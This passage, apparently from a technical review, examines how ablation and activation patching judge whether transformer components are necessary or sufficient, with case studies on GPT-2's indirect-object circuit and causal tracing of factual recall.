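# Fragility of necessity and sufficiency tests in neural networks

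## How ablation and patching test necessity and sufficiency

A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by a training procedure, so nobody has a written account of how the finished network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply one by studying the network's internal parts. Much of their evidence comes from interfering with a part and observing how the behaviour changes, a method biologists used long before them. Researchers call a part necessary if the behaviour vanishes when they disable it, and sufficient if the behaviour appears when they restore only that part or leave it to work alone.

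Whether a part of a network counts as necessary or sufficient depends a good deal on what the experimenter substitutes for the part's normal output, what text the network is processing, how the experimenter scores success, and whether they break a working network or repair a broken one. Several published conclusions have changed when later researchers altered one of these choices but left the network as it was.

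A component here is any part of a network that researchers can alter separately. A circuit is a subset of components and their connections that someone claims carries out one behaviour.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformer language models. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a long list of numbers, which serves as the starting value of a running total for that token's position. This running total is called the residual stream. In each layer, components take the current total as input and add their results to it.

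The components that do the adding are attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives a weight to the current position and each earlier one, then adds to the current position a processed blend of the information at the positions with high weight. Researchers say that the head "attends" to those positions. An MLP block processes each position separately and contains neurons, each of which outputs a single number. A component's activation is the set of numbers it produces on a given text. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads.

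After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. For the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the sensible continuation is "Mary" and the likely mistake is "John". The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is called the logit difference, and it is the most common measure in this literature. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on prompts of this kind. Logits are logarithmic, so at that value the model rates "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

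Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two reasons to measure the difference between logits. A component that raises the scores of all names equally cancels out in the subtraction. And since components add to a common stream, their contributions to the logit difference also roughly add. Contributions to probabilities do not, because the same boost of 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The choice of metric matters even before any intervention on the model. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but an average probability of only 49%. On its own set of such prompts, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because other words can score higher than both names.

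### Ablation and patching, run by run

Ablation needs only one prompt. The experimenter runs the unmodified model on it and records the logit difference, then runs the model again, replacing one component's activation with a substitute and recomputing everything downstream. The drop in the logit difference is the component's measured effect.

The substitute can be zeros (zero ablation), the component's average activation over many texts (mean ablation), its activation from some other prompt (resample ablation), or the constant that reduces the model's performance least (optimal ablation). Wang and colleagues tried zeros and found the results noisy. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset. They settled on averages over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, which remove the information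 about which name occurs twice but keep the information that a name occurs at that position. Zeros can also push the model off-distribution, into an internal state that it would not reach on ordinary inputs, where it may fail for reasons that have little to do with the component's function.

Activation patching uses two prompts. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt resembles it but does not. For the clean prompt above, a corrupted partner could be "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to", where no name repeats and so no name is the obvious answer. The procedure then takes four runs:

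1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save all activations. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is large, say 3.5.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save those activations too. Neither "Mary" nor "John" occurs in the text, so the difference between their logits is now close to 0.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one head's activation with the value saved from the corrupted run. This is noising, the same operation as resample ablation. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.5, the head was doing something that the behaviour needed.
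4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the head's activation with the value saved from the clean run. This is denoising. If the difference climbs from 0 to 0.3, the head by itself brings back a little of the behaviour.

The figures are invented, but a mismatch like the one between a loss of 1.0 and a gain of 0.3 is common because a component's measured effect depends partly on the state of the rest of the network. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating the two directions as symmetric.

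Patching also tests only what differs between the two prompts. Some components of GPT-2 small presumably detect that the text is English, and their activations will be much the same for John and Mary as for Gary and Nora. Swapping those activations changes little, although the model might perform badly without these components. A patching experiment can therefore show only that a component is necessary for handling the difference between the two prompts. This is mostly convenient for experimenters, who can choose the prompts to isolate what they want to study. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a good model completes with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark, while patching from the Italian version of the sentence locates those that process the language.

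The corrupted prompt can also mislead if it swaps the roles, so that Mary gives John the drink. The logit difference then starts at around −3.5, and a patch that merely breaks the model and makes all its scores equal will raise the difference to 0, which would count as half of a full recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the scores of the individual answers as well.

### Four tests of a whole circuit

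Researchers check a proposed circuit by applying the same operations to many components at once. They can start from the clean or the corrupted prompt, and can intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) sets out the four combinations and the result each should give if the circuit is right. The last column of the table applies the ordinary meanings of "necessity" and "sufficiency".

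| Prompt | Intervention | Predicted result | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the circuit (knockout test) | Behaviour disappears | Circuit is necessary |
| Clean | Ablate everything outside it (isolation test) | Behaviour remains | Circuit is sufficient |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | Behaviour returns | Circuit is sufficient |
| Corrupted | Restore everything outside it | Behaviour stays absent | Circuit is necessary |

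Two of the tests concern sufficiency, and the isolation test is the stricter one. When an experimenter restores the circuit in a corrupted run, components outside the circuit can still process the restored signal and pass it on, so they may account for some of the recovery. The isolation test prevents this by holding everything outside the circuit at a value that carries no information about the clean prompt. Miller and colleagues compared the procedures of seven published studies and found that each differed from all the others in at least one respect.

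Papers differ in how they use the labels "necessary" and "sufficient", as well as in their procedures. Heimersheim and Nanda use "necessary" for noising and "sufficient" for denoising. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), who study how language models complete syllogisms in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, test their circuit only by mean ablation. They call it necessary if ablating it hurts performance, and sufficient if performance survives the ablation of all other heads. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), on a model of proteins, also tests sufficiency by ablation, setting everything outside the circuit to zero. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines sufficiency much as these ablation studies do, requiring that the behaviour occur when only the component is active, but it prescribes denoising as the test. In a denoising run, every other component is also active,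 processing the corrupted prompt.

This wording matters because the tests can pick out sets of very different sizes. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traced circuits for the distinction between living and lifeless things in four models. Circuits that could do the task alone were often large, yet ablating only the 20 top-ranked connections from the full model pushed its score below a tenth of normal in all four. A reader told only that "the circuit" passed its test can't tell which of these sets is meant.

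### Two toy networks

A component can pass one test and fail another without any experimental error, and an example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows why. Imagine two components, A and B, that feed an output C. Each takes the value 0 or 1. On the clean prompt A and B are both 1, and on the corrupted prompt both are 0. In one network C is 1 only if A and B both are (A AND B). In the other, C is 1 if at least one of them is (A OR B). Both networks give 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so from the outside they look identical. Patching one component at a time changes the output as follows:

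| Network | Noise A | Noise B | Denoise A | Denoise B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| A OR B | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

In the AND network, noising A leaves B at 1, but C needs both, so the output drops to 0. An experimenter who noises one component at a time therefore finds that both A and B matter. If the experimenter instead denoises one component at a time, the other stays at its corrupted value of 0, so the output stays at 0 and neither component seems to matter. The OR network gives the opposite pattern. Noising A has no effect because B keeps the output at 1, while denoising either component raises the output to 1.

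Attention heads in transformers approximate an AND gate when a later head needs an earlier head's output, and an OR gate when several heads perform the same function in parallel. Some heads compensate for another only after the experimenter ablates it, which makes the ablated head look less important than it was.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the trouble with OR to the theory of causation behind these experiments. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, one event depends causally on another if it would occur when the other does and would not occur otherwise. When two causes are each enough, which philosophers call overdetermination, the event would still occur if one were absent. Neither cause meets the second condition, so the account seems to leave the event with no cause. Mueller argues that interpretability research has adopted this definition and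 therefore systematically misses redundant components.

Patching A and B together would reveal the OR, because the output drops only when both are 0. Noising one component at a time always leaves the output at 1, which is also what an experimenter would see if C did not depend on A or B. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, make the general point that a hypothesis can agree with every single-component measurement and still mispredict what happens when two components change at once. Testing every combination is impractical because the number of combinations doubles with each added component.

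Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the disagreement between the two tests to classify connections. They add a third type, the ADDER, where C is the sum of A and B and each test detects both parts. They then search for a circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising. Connections found only by noising belong to ANDs, those found only by denoising belong to ORs, and those found by both belong to ADDERs. This works only if the two searches are equally sensitive. If one is slightly more lenient, additive connections are misclassified as ANDs or ORs. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) instead ranks attention heads by a combined score for necessity and sufficiency, which gives a head in an OR some credit but doesn't show why.

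Ablation and patching can also disagree for reasons other than logic gates. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that the effect of patching a component depends on how much its signal differs between the two prompts, whereas the effect of ablating it depends on its signal on just one of them. Neither quantity limits the other. Several redundant components can each be sufficient under patching while none is necessary under ablation, much as in the OR network.

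The results also depend on a component's place in the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both input words are all necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron as sufficient, because its saved activation already contains the result of the upstream computation on the clean prompt. The neuron still depends on the head, without which it would not have produced that activation.

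### From an average effect to a claim about one prompt

Researchers rarely report results for one prompt. They average over hundreds or thousands, and then often write that they have found "the mechanism" of the behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, object to that step. In their analysis, a typical patching experiment on a set of components S establishes an inequality between two averages:

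average over x of p(y | do(S := s′), x) ≠ average over x of p(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's output, and do(S := s′) means that the experimenter has forced S to take the value s′. The inequality means that forcing S shifts the output on average. Joshi and colleagues call this sufficiency, but in a weaker sense than any in the table of four tests, since it requires only that the intervention change the output. The inequality does not support the claim that S was necessary on a particular prompt, meaning that the output would have been different without S. Nor does it support calling S *the* mechanism, which adds the claim that no other route would produce the output.

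The toy networks show that an average effect can differ greatly from the effects on individual prompts. Suppose a model behaves like A AND B on half of the prompts and like A OR B on the other half. Noising A lowers the average output from 1 to 0.5, a large effect, even though A isn't necessary on any of the OR prompts. Averaging can also hide an effect. If ablating a head raises the logit difference by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the mean effect is zero and the analysis misses the head.

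A patient in a drug trial receives either the drug or the placebo, but an experimenter can run a neural network on the same prompt with and without ablating S. This makes it possible, to some extent, to check a claim about a single case, and reporting results prompt by prompt would deal with the averaging problem. But Joshi and colleagues hold that such a claim also requires a model of what stays fixed, and they seem to be right. "Without S" could mean setting S to zero, to its mean or to its value on another prompt, and later components could either recompute or keep their original values. These choices define different experiments, which can give different answers for the same prompt. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives a similar rule that necessity and sufficiency are relative to the interventions and contexts tested.

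Joshi and colleagues endorse running both noising and denoising. That helps with the AND and OR cases, but it does not establish uniqueness. If A feeds B and B alone feeds the output, A and B each pass both tests, but neither is the whole mechanism. Joshi and colleagues also reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half allow a stronger reading than the evidence supports. They concede that the verbs in these claims, such as "encodes" and "mediates", may reflect the field's habits more than any mistake about causes.

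### The indirect object identification circuit

The sentence about John giving Mary a drink comes from the most studied example in this literature, a task that Wang and colleagues named indirect object identification (IOI). They built prompts from 15 sentence templates with interchangeable names, places and objects. They chose the task because a short procedure solves it: list the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. They then searched GPT-2 small for the attention heads that do this, working backwards from the logits with path patching. In this form of patching, the substituted activation reaches only selected later components. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Below, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both heads and layers numbered from zero.

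- **Name Mover Heads** (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) attend from the end of the prompt to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.
- **Negative Name Mover Heads** (10.7, 11.10) attend to names in the same way but lower their scores, so they work against the right answer.
- **S-Inhibition Heads** (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) attend to the second "John" and turn the Name Mover Heads' attention away from "John", the subject (hence the S).
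- **Duplicate Token Heads** (0.1, 0.10, 3.0) attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has occurred before.
- **Previous Token Heads** (2.2, 4.11) copy information about the first "John" to the token right after it.
- **Induction Heads** (5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9) use that copy to detect the repetition by a second route.
- **Backup Name Mover Heads** (9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9) do little until someone ablates the Name Mover Heads, and then take over their work.

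The choice of corrupted prompt affected the results of this original study. Wang and colleagues patched the four S-Inhibition Heads with activations from altered sentences. Replacing the names with random ones, while keeping their order of repetition, reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Keeping the repeated name but swapping the positions of the first two names reduced it to −0.99, so the model now favoured "John". The researchers concluded that these heads mainly pass on the repeated name's position and, to a lesser degree, its identity. An experiment using only random names would have made the heads seem far less important.

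Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit in isolation by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's mean, while leaving all MLP blocks untouched. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it reached 87% of normal performance, a measure researchers call faithfulness. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the Backup and Negative Name Mover Heads, did at least as well, with a gap of only 0.1. The isolation test therefore gave no reason to include the other half of the circuit, because the smaller circuit could maintain the output alone, as one branch of an OR can.

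Wang and colleagues had foreseen this and added a stricter criterion, completeness. They removed the same set of heads, K, from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the two. If the circuit contains everything that the model uses, the removal should affect both equally, whatever K is. (Chen and colleagues use "completeness" for the damage to the model when the whole circuit is removed, which amounts to the knockout test.) When K was drawn at random or consisted of one whole group of heads, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model, but the 13-head version visibly did not. They then used a search procedure to build K head by head, making the gap as large as possible. It found sets for which the 26-head circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and by this measure the larger circuit was hardly better than the smaller one.

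## Factual recall in GPT-2 XL under different corruptions and metrics

The prompt in the IOI task contains the right answer, but to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a language model has to recall a fact it learned in training. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where this recall happens in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights (the numbers set by training). They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall the fact at the last token of the subject's name, here the end of "Space Needle".

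A family of methods for editing facts in language models relies on that conclusion. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) reran the experiment with different settings. Under other reasonable settings, both the middle layers and the last subject token stood out much less.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues' method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising in which the corrupted run uses the same words as the clean one. The experimenter adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a normal distribution) to the subject tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model starts from. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The experimenter then restores a chosen activation to its clean value and measures how far the probability of "Seattle" rises.

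The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5% across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Restoring the whole residual stream at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, about a third of the loss, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring activations in late layers at the last token of the prompt also had large effects, as expected so close to the output.

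The 6.6 points come from restoring ten MLP layers together. Meng and colleagues found negligible effects when they restored one layer at a time, which they took to mean that the model accumulates the information over many layers. They therefore restored windows of ten adjacent layers and plotted each result at the window's centre.

Meng and colleagues also tried to show that the effect of restoring a state depends on the MLP blocks. They restored the residual stream at one token in a low layer but held the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the noised run. Restoring low layers then lost its effect, so the restored signal evidently has to pass through the MLP blocks above. Freezing attention made no comparable difference. They proposed that middle MLP blocks take in a representation of the subject and output its remembered properties, which attention later carries to the end of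 the prompt.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested whether the result depended on the form of corruption. The pattern held when the noise also covered the token after the subject, when it came from a uniform distribution, and when it matched the mean and covariance of real embeddings. With much weaker noise, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs was too small to measure anything. But all of these variants added or substituted random numbers, and none replaced the subject with another real one. Individual facts also departed from the average. For the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", and GPT-2 XL's prediction of where Madame de Montesson died seemed to depend mainly on "Madame".

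### Replacing the subject instead of adding noise

Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens, so activations from one can be patched into the other, and they used each in turn as the clean and the corrupted prompt. GPT-2 XL gave the right answers an average probability of 49.0%. They compared two corruptions, Gaussian noise and a swapped subject, restoring five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the last subject token.

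With noise, the familiar peak appeared around layer 16. With a swapped subject, the peak barely stood out on either metric, probability or logit difference. Over several window sizes, it was two to five times higher with noise than with a swapped subject.

Part of the gap may arise because the two corruptions remove different information. Kinkakuji Temple is also a landmark in a city, so the swap preserves the network's representation of "landmark", whereas noise can remove it. Under noise, a restored MLP window could then score highly for bringing back general information about the subject as well as the particular fact. Zhang and Nanda suspect a different cause. They think noise may push the model off-distribution, and they looked for evidence of this in the IOI task.

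Noise doesn't always exaggerate the MLP peak. In the paper's experiment on addition and subtraction problems in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, replacing the numbers gave a sharper peak than noise did, by a factor of up to four. For multiplication, the two corruptions gave nearly the same result. So dividing a noise-based result by a fixed number won't correct it.

### Measuring probability or logit difference

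The original claim also concerns token position. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP windows at every position, summed the effects over all layers, and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens. A ratio above 1 means the total effect was larger at the last subject token.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
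| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The setting closest to the original study, noise corruption measured by probability, gives a ratio of 1.74. Measuring the same noise and patches by logit difference lowers the ratio to 0.77, and the middle tokens outweigh the last one. Swapping the subject instead of adding noise raises the ratio on both metrics, which weakens the evidence for the middle layers and strengthens it for the last token. The experimenters also found in GPT-J that the last subject token is more prominent when effects are measured by probability.

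The metrics presumably diverge because equal boosts to a logit can raise a probability by very different amounts. If restoring the last token gives a few large boosts that make the answer likely, and restoring the middle tokens gives many small ones that leave it unlikely, the last token will score higher on probability. A noisy prompt has no wrong answer to subtract, which complicates the comparison, so Zhang and Nanda used the one from the paired prompt.

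### Restoring windows of layers

Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of MLP layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The two would match if the layers contributed independently. With noise and probability, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. Most other combinations of settings gave an excess of at least 20%. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15, so a high peak for a window does not necessarily mean that the layer in its middle is important by itself.

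Some of the original peak's height therefore comes from the layers' joint effect and can't be attributed to any single layer. Zhang and Nanda advise starting with single layers and using windows only when the single-layer effects are too small to see.

The same problem can occur inside a single layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, added noise to the subject and measured logit difference after restoring a whole block at the last token of the prompt. This worked in both Qwen3-30B and Mixtral. They then restored single experts. In Qwen3-30B, one expert accounted for 51.4% of its block's effect. In Mixtral, the expert they had singled out restored less than other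 active experts in the same layer, and only the pair chosen by the router stood out from comparable pairs.

### The same comparison on the IOI heads

Zhang and Nanda used the IOI task to compare which attention heads each variant found in GPT-2 small, because IOI has an agreed circuit to check a method against and factual recall does not. They corrupted the second "John" in the sentence about the drink, either by adding noise to it or by replacing it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then restored one head at a time and averaged the effects over 500 prompts. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. Besides the two usual metrics, they tried KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole next-token distribution is from the clean run's.

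| Corruption | Metric | Heads detected as helpful | Heads detected as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Swapped name | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Swapped name | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
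| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Six combinations gave five different lists of heads. Every head listed belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, so the errors are mostly missing heads, and some of these omissions are serious. All six lists lack 9.6 and 10.0, two of the three Name Mover Heads that copy "Mary" to the output.

Zhang and Nanda also corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", with noise or with unrelated names, and left the second "John" unchanged. Five of the six combinations of corruption and metric now detected all three Name Mover Heads. The sixth, which used unrelated names and measured probability, detected only 9.9. None of the six detected the S-Inhibition Heads, which were prominent in the table above.

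This makes sense because the two corruptions change different information. Turning the second "John" into "Mary" keeps both names available but changes which one is repeated, so patching identifies heads that pass on information about the repetition. Replacing the earlier names changes which names can be copied, so patching identifies the heads that copy them. Both lists are correct, but someone who ran only one of these experiments would miss a whole stage of the circuit. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different tokens wherever the prompt allows.

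#### Why probability misses a harmful head

Head 11.10, a Negative Name Mover Head, is missing from the second row of the table because of simple arithmetic. With the name swapped, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03. A probability can't go below zero, so for any restored head:

effect = P(Mary, patched) − P(Mary, corrupted) ≥ 0 − 0.03 = −0.03

The mean effect over all heads was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015. A harmful head counted as detected only if its effect was more than two standard deviations below the mean, that is, below 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. This threshold is only 0.003 above the floor. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, so it was not detected.

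Yet −0.022 is a large effect when the starting probability is 0.03. On a prompt with exactly those values, the head would have cut the probability to 0.008, removing nearly three quarters of it. An equal shift on the logit scale would lower a probability of 0.50 to about 0.21. Under noise, "Mary" keeps an average probability of 0.13, so it can fall further, and both Negative Name Movers pass the threshold. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" dropped to 0.0005. The probability metric then missed both heads, while the logit difference could still detect them.

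#### Whether noise breaks the model

One entry in the table, for head 0.10, has the wrong sign. This Duplicate Token Head normally helps the model detect the repetition, but under noise it appears harmful on two of the metrics and, to a lesser degree, on the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda found that its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared under noise. The head is in the first layer and reads the corrupted embedding directly, so it seems likely to have stopped working normally.

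Zhang and Nanda then looked at the Name Mover Heads, which give "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention on clean prompts. When the name is swapped, the heads behave the same way with the roles reversed. Under noise, they give 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to the first "John". Zhang and Nanda count this as a sign of disruption, but a network that was working normally might split its attention the same way if it lacked information about which name had occurred twice.

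A repair experiment gives better evidence. The S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name, so if a corruption removes only the information about the repetition, restoring the S-Inhibition Heads' clean values should repair the output. With the swapped name, this restored the logit difference to 1.04, on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean one. With noise, it reached only 0.49 and the Name Mover Heads did not return to their normal attention, so the noise must also have affected them in some other way. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and it comes from one task in one small model.

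Noise also did poorly on a task that asks GPT-2 small to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a later year. With logit difference as the metric, replacing "45" with "01" identified five heads as helpful. Adding noise identified three of those five and two others as helpful, and three more as harmful. Earlier studies of this task had found four of the five heads identified by replacement.

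Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens whenever the prompt has a natural counterpart of the same length, and using noise otherwise. They prefer the logit difference as a metric, accept the KL divergence for finding circuits, and advise against probability. They tested models with up to 6 billion weights and patched only from clean to corrupted runs. Token replacement can also produce the false half-recovery that Heimersheim and Nanda describe.

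### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Meng and colleagues also supported their conclusion with ROME, a method they developed to rewrite a fact by changing a single MLP layer. ROME treats one of the layer's weight matrices, W, as a lookup table. Multiplying W by a vector k that represents the subject gives a vector v that carries the subject's properties. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME searches for a new v that produces the answer "Paris", then changes W so that k yields the new v, while disturbing everything else stored in W as little as possible. ROME worked well in the layers that causal tracing had identified, which Meng and colleagues took as evidence that those layers store facts.

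Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best in the layers where tracing locates a fact, using 652 facts in GPT-J. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a range of layers, then edited the fact at the same layers and recorded how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability each edit achieved. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers usually edited, but edits in those layers still changed these facts.

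The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those numbers may make the negative result look slightly stronger than it is, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation among facts for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance. That left much of the variance unexplained, yet tracing accounted for at most another 3.2 percentage points. The clearest positive relationship was still weak. It appeared when they fine-tuned the model to give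 the true answer despite noise on the subject, which makes the editing problem resemble causal tracing itself.

Hase and colleagues' suggested explanation is that many layers *could* store a given fact, some of them happen to, and an edit elsewhere can override what those layers contribute. On this account, tracing identifies where the model carries the information, while editing identifies where a change will alter the output. A successful edit shows that changing a layer is sufficient to change the answer, but not that the layer stored the original fact. They also noted that ROME performs better on average at the last subject token than at other tokens, as tracing would suggest, and they did not conclude that tracing is worthless.

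*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) is slightly more favorable to causal tracing. It chose which layers to edit in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B with causal tracing and with a gradient method, which estimates how small changes to a layer's weights would affect the output. The gradient method did better in most settings, but in GPT-2 XL its average advantage on a combined score was only 1.94%, and tracing still did better than picking layers at random. The paper also found that editing one fixed layer often works nearly as well as editing the best layer for each fact. This fits the earlier finding that the layer edited matters much more than where tracing places the fact.

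### The choice of facts and newer models

The original average may also mix different behaviours. A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it remembers the fact, or because the name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 known facts behind the original result and judged that the model's answers for 510 of them probably rely on such shortcuts. They then built separate sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. Causal tracing confirmed the role of middle MLP blocks when the model had memorised the exact fact. For shortcuts and guesses, late MLP blocks at the last token of the prompt mattered more. The original claim therefore holds best for recall of memorised facts, which it was meant to describe, and averaging over all correct answers obscures this difference.

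*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced facts in 17 models and found the early MLP pattern in most GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention layers at the last subject token had a large effect as well. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, however, holding the most important attention layers at their corrupted values reduced the effect of restoring the residual stream by only 8%. Doing the same to MLP layers reduced it by 84%.

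Choe and colleagues then ran a third test, in which they zeroed each module's output over five layers and counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions still related to the subject. Early attention in Qwen mattered again in this test. They trust this result over the second test's because information may be able to bypass a blocked attention layer in the second test. But they also changed the replacement value and the metric, and either change could explain some of the disagreement.

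Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, also traced the 7-billion-weight version of a Qwen model and found that early attention mattered less than the MLP blocks. The same MLP site appeared in LLaMA-3-8B and in two diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. The best layers for editing overlapped with this site but did not match it, so Park and Jo chose their editing layers by testing them. Both studies corrupted the subject with Gaussian noise and used probability as the tracing metric. They show that the early MLP site recurs in newer models under the original settings, but not whether its peak would remain if the subject were swapped for another.

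The layer where the effect peaks also depends on the form of the knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. The effect peaked in earlier layers when the prompts stated a rule as a formula or a description, and in the middle layers when they gave an instance of the rule.

Researchers who edit models still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) reports a peak at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B and edits layers 2 to 7 on that basis. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that checking such choices is circular if the "true" location comes from another localisation method, since both methods may be wrong. It instead decides which weights will store some information before the model sees it, so that researchers can compare the location a method finds with the known one.

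## How the score of one GPT-2 circuit depends on the ablation

Researchers use causal tracing to find one important place in a network, but they use the isolation test to evaluate a whole circuit. They usually report the result as a single percentage, which is 87% for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Miller and colleagues varied only the details of the test, keeping the same circuit and model, and got scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%.

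### The published test

The faithfulness score divides the logit difference of the isolated circuit by that of the full model, after averaging each over all prompts:

faithfulness = (average logit difference of circuit ÷ average logit difference of model) × 100%

Wang and colleagues obtained a score of 3.10 ÷ 3.56, or 87%, for the IOI circuit. The score exceeds 100% if the circuit favours "Mary" more strongly than the whole model does, and it is negative if the circuit favours "John".

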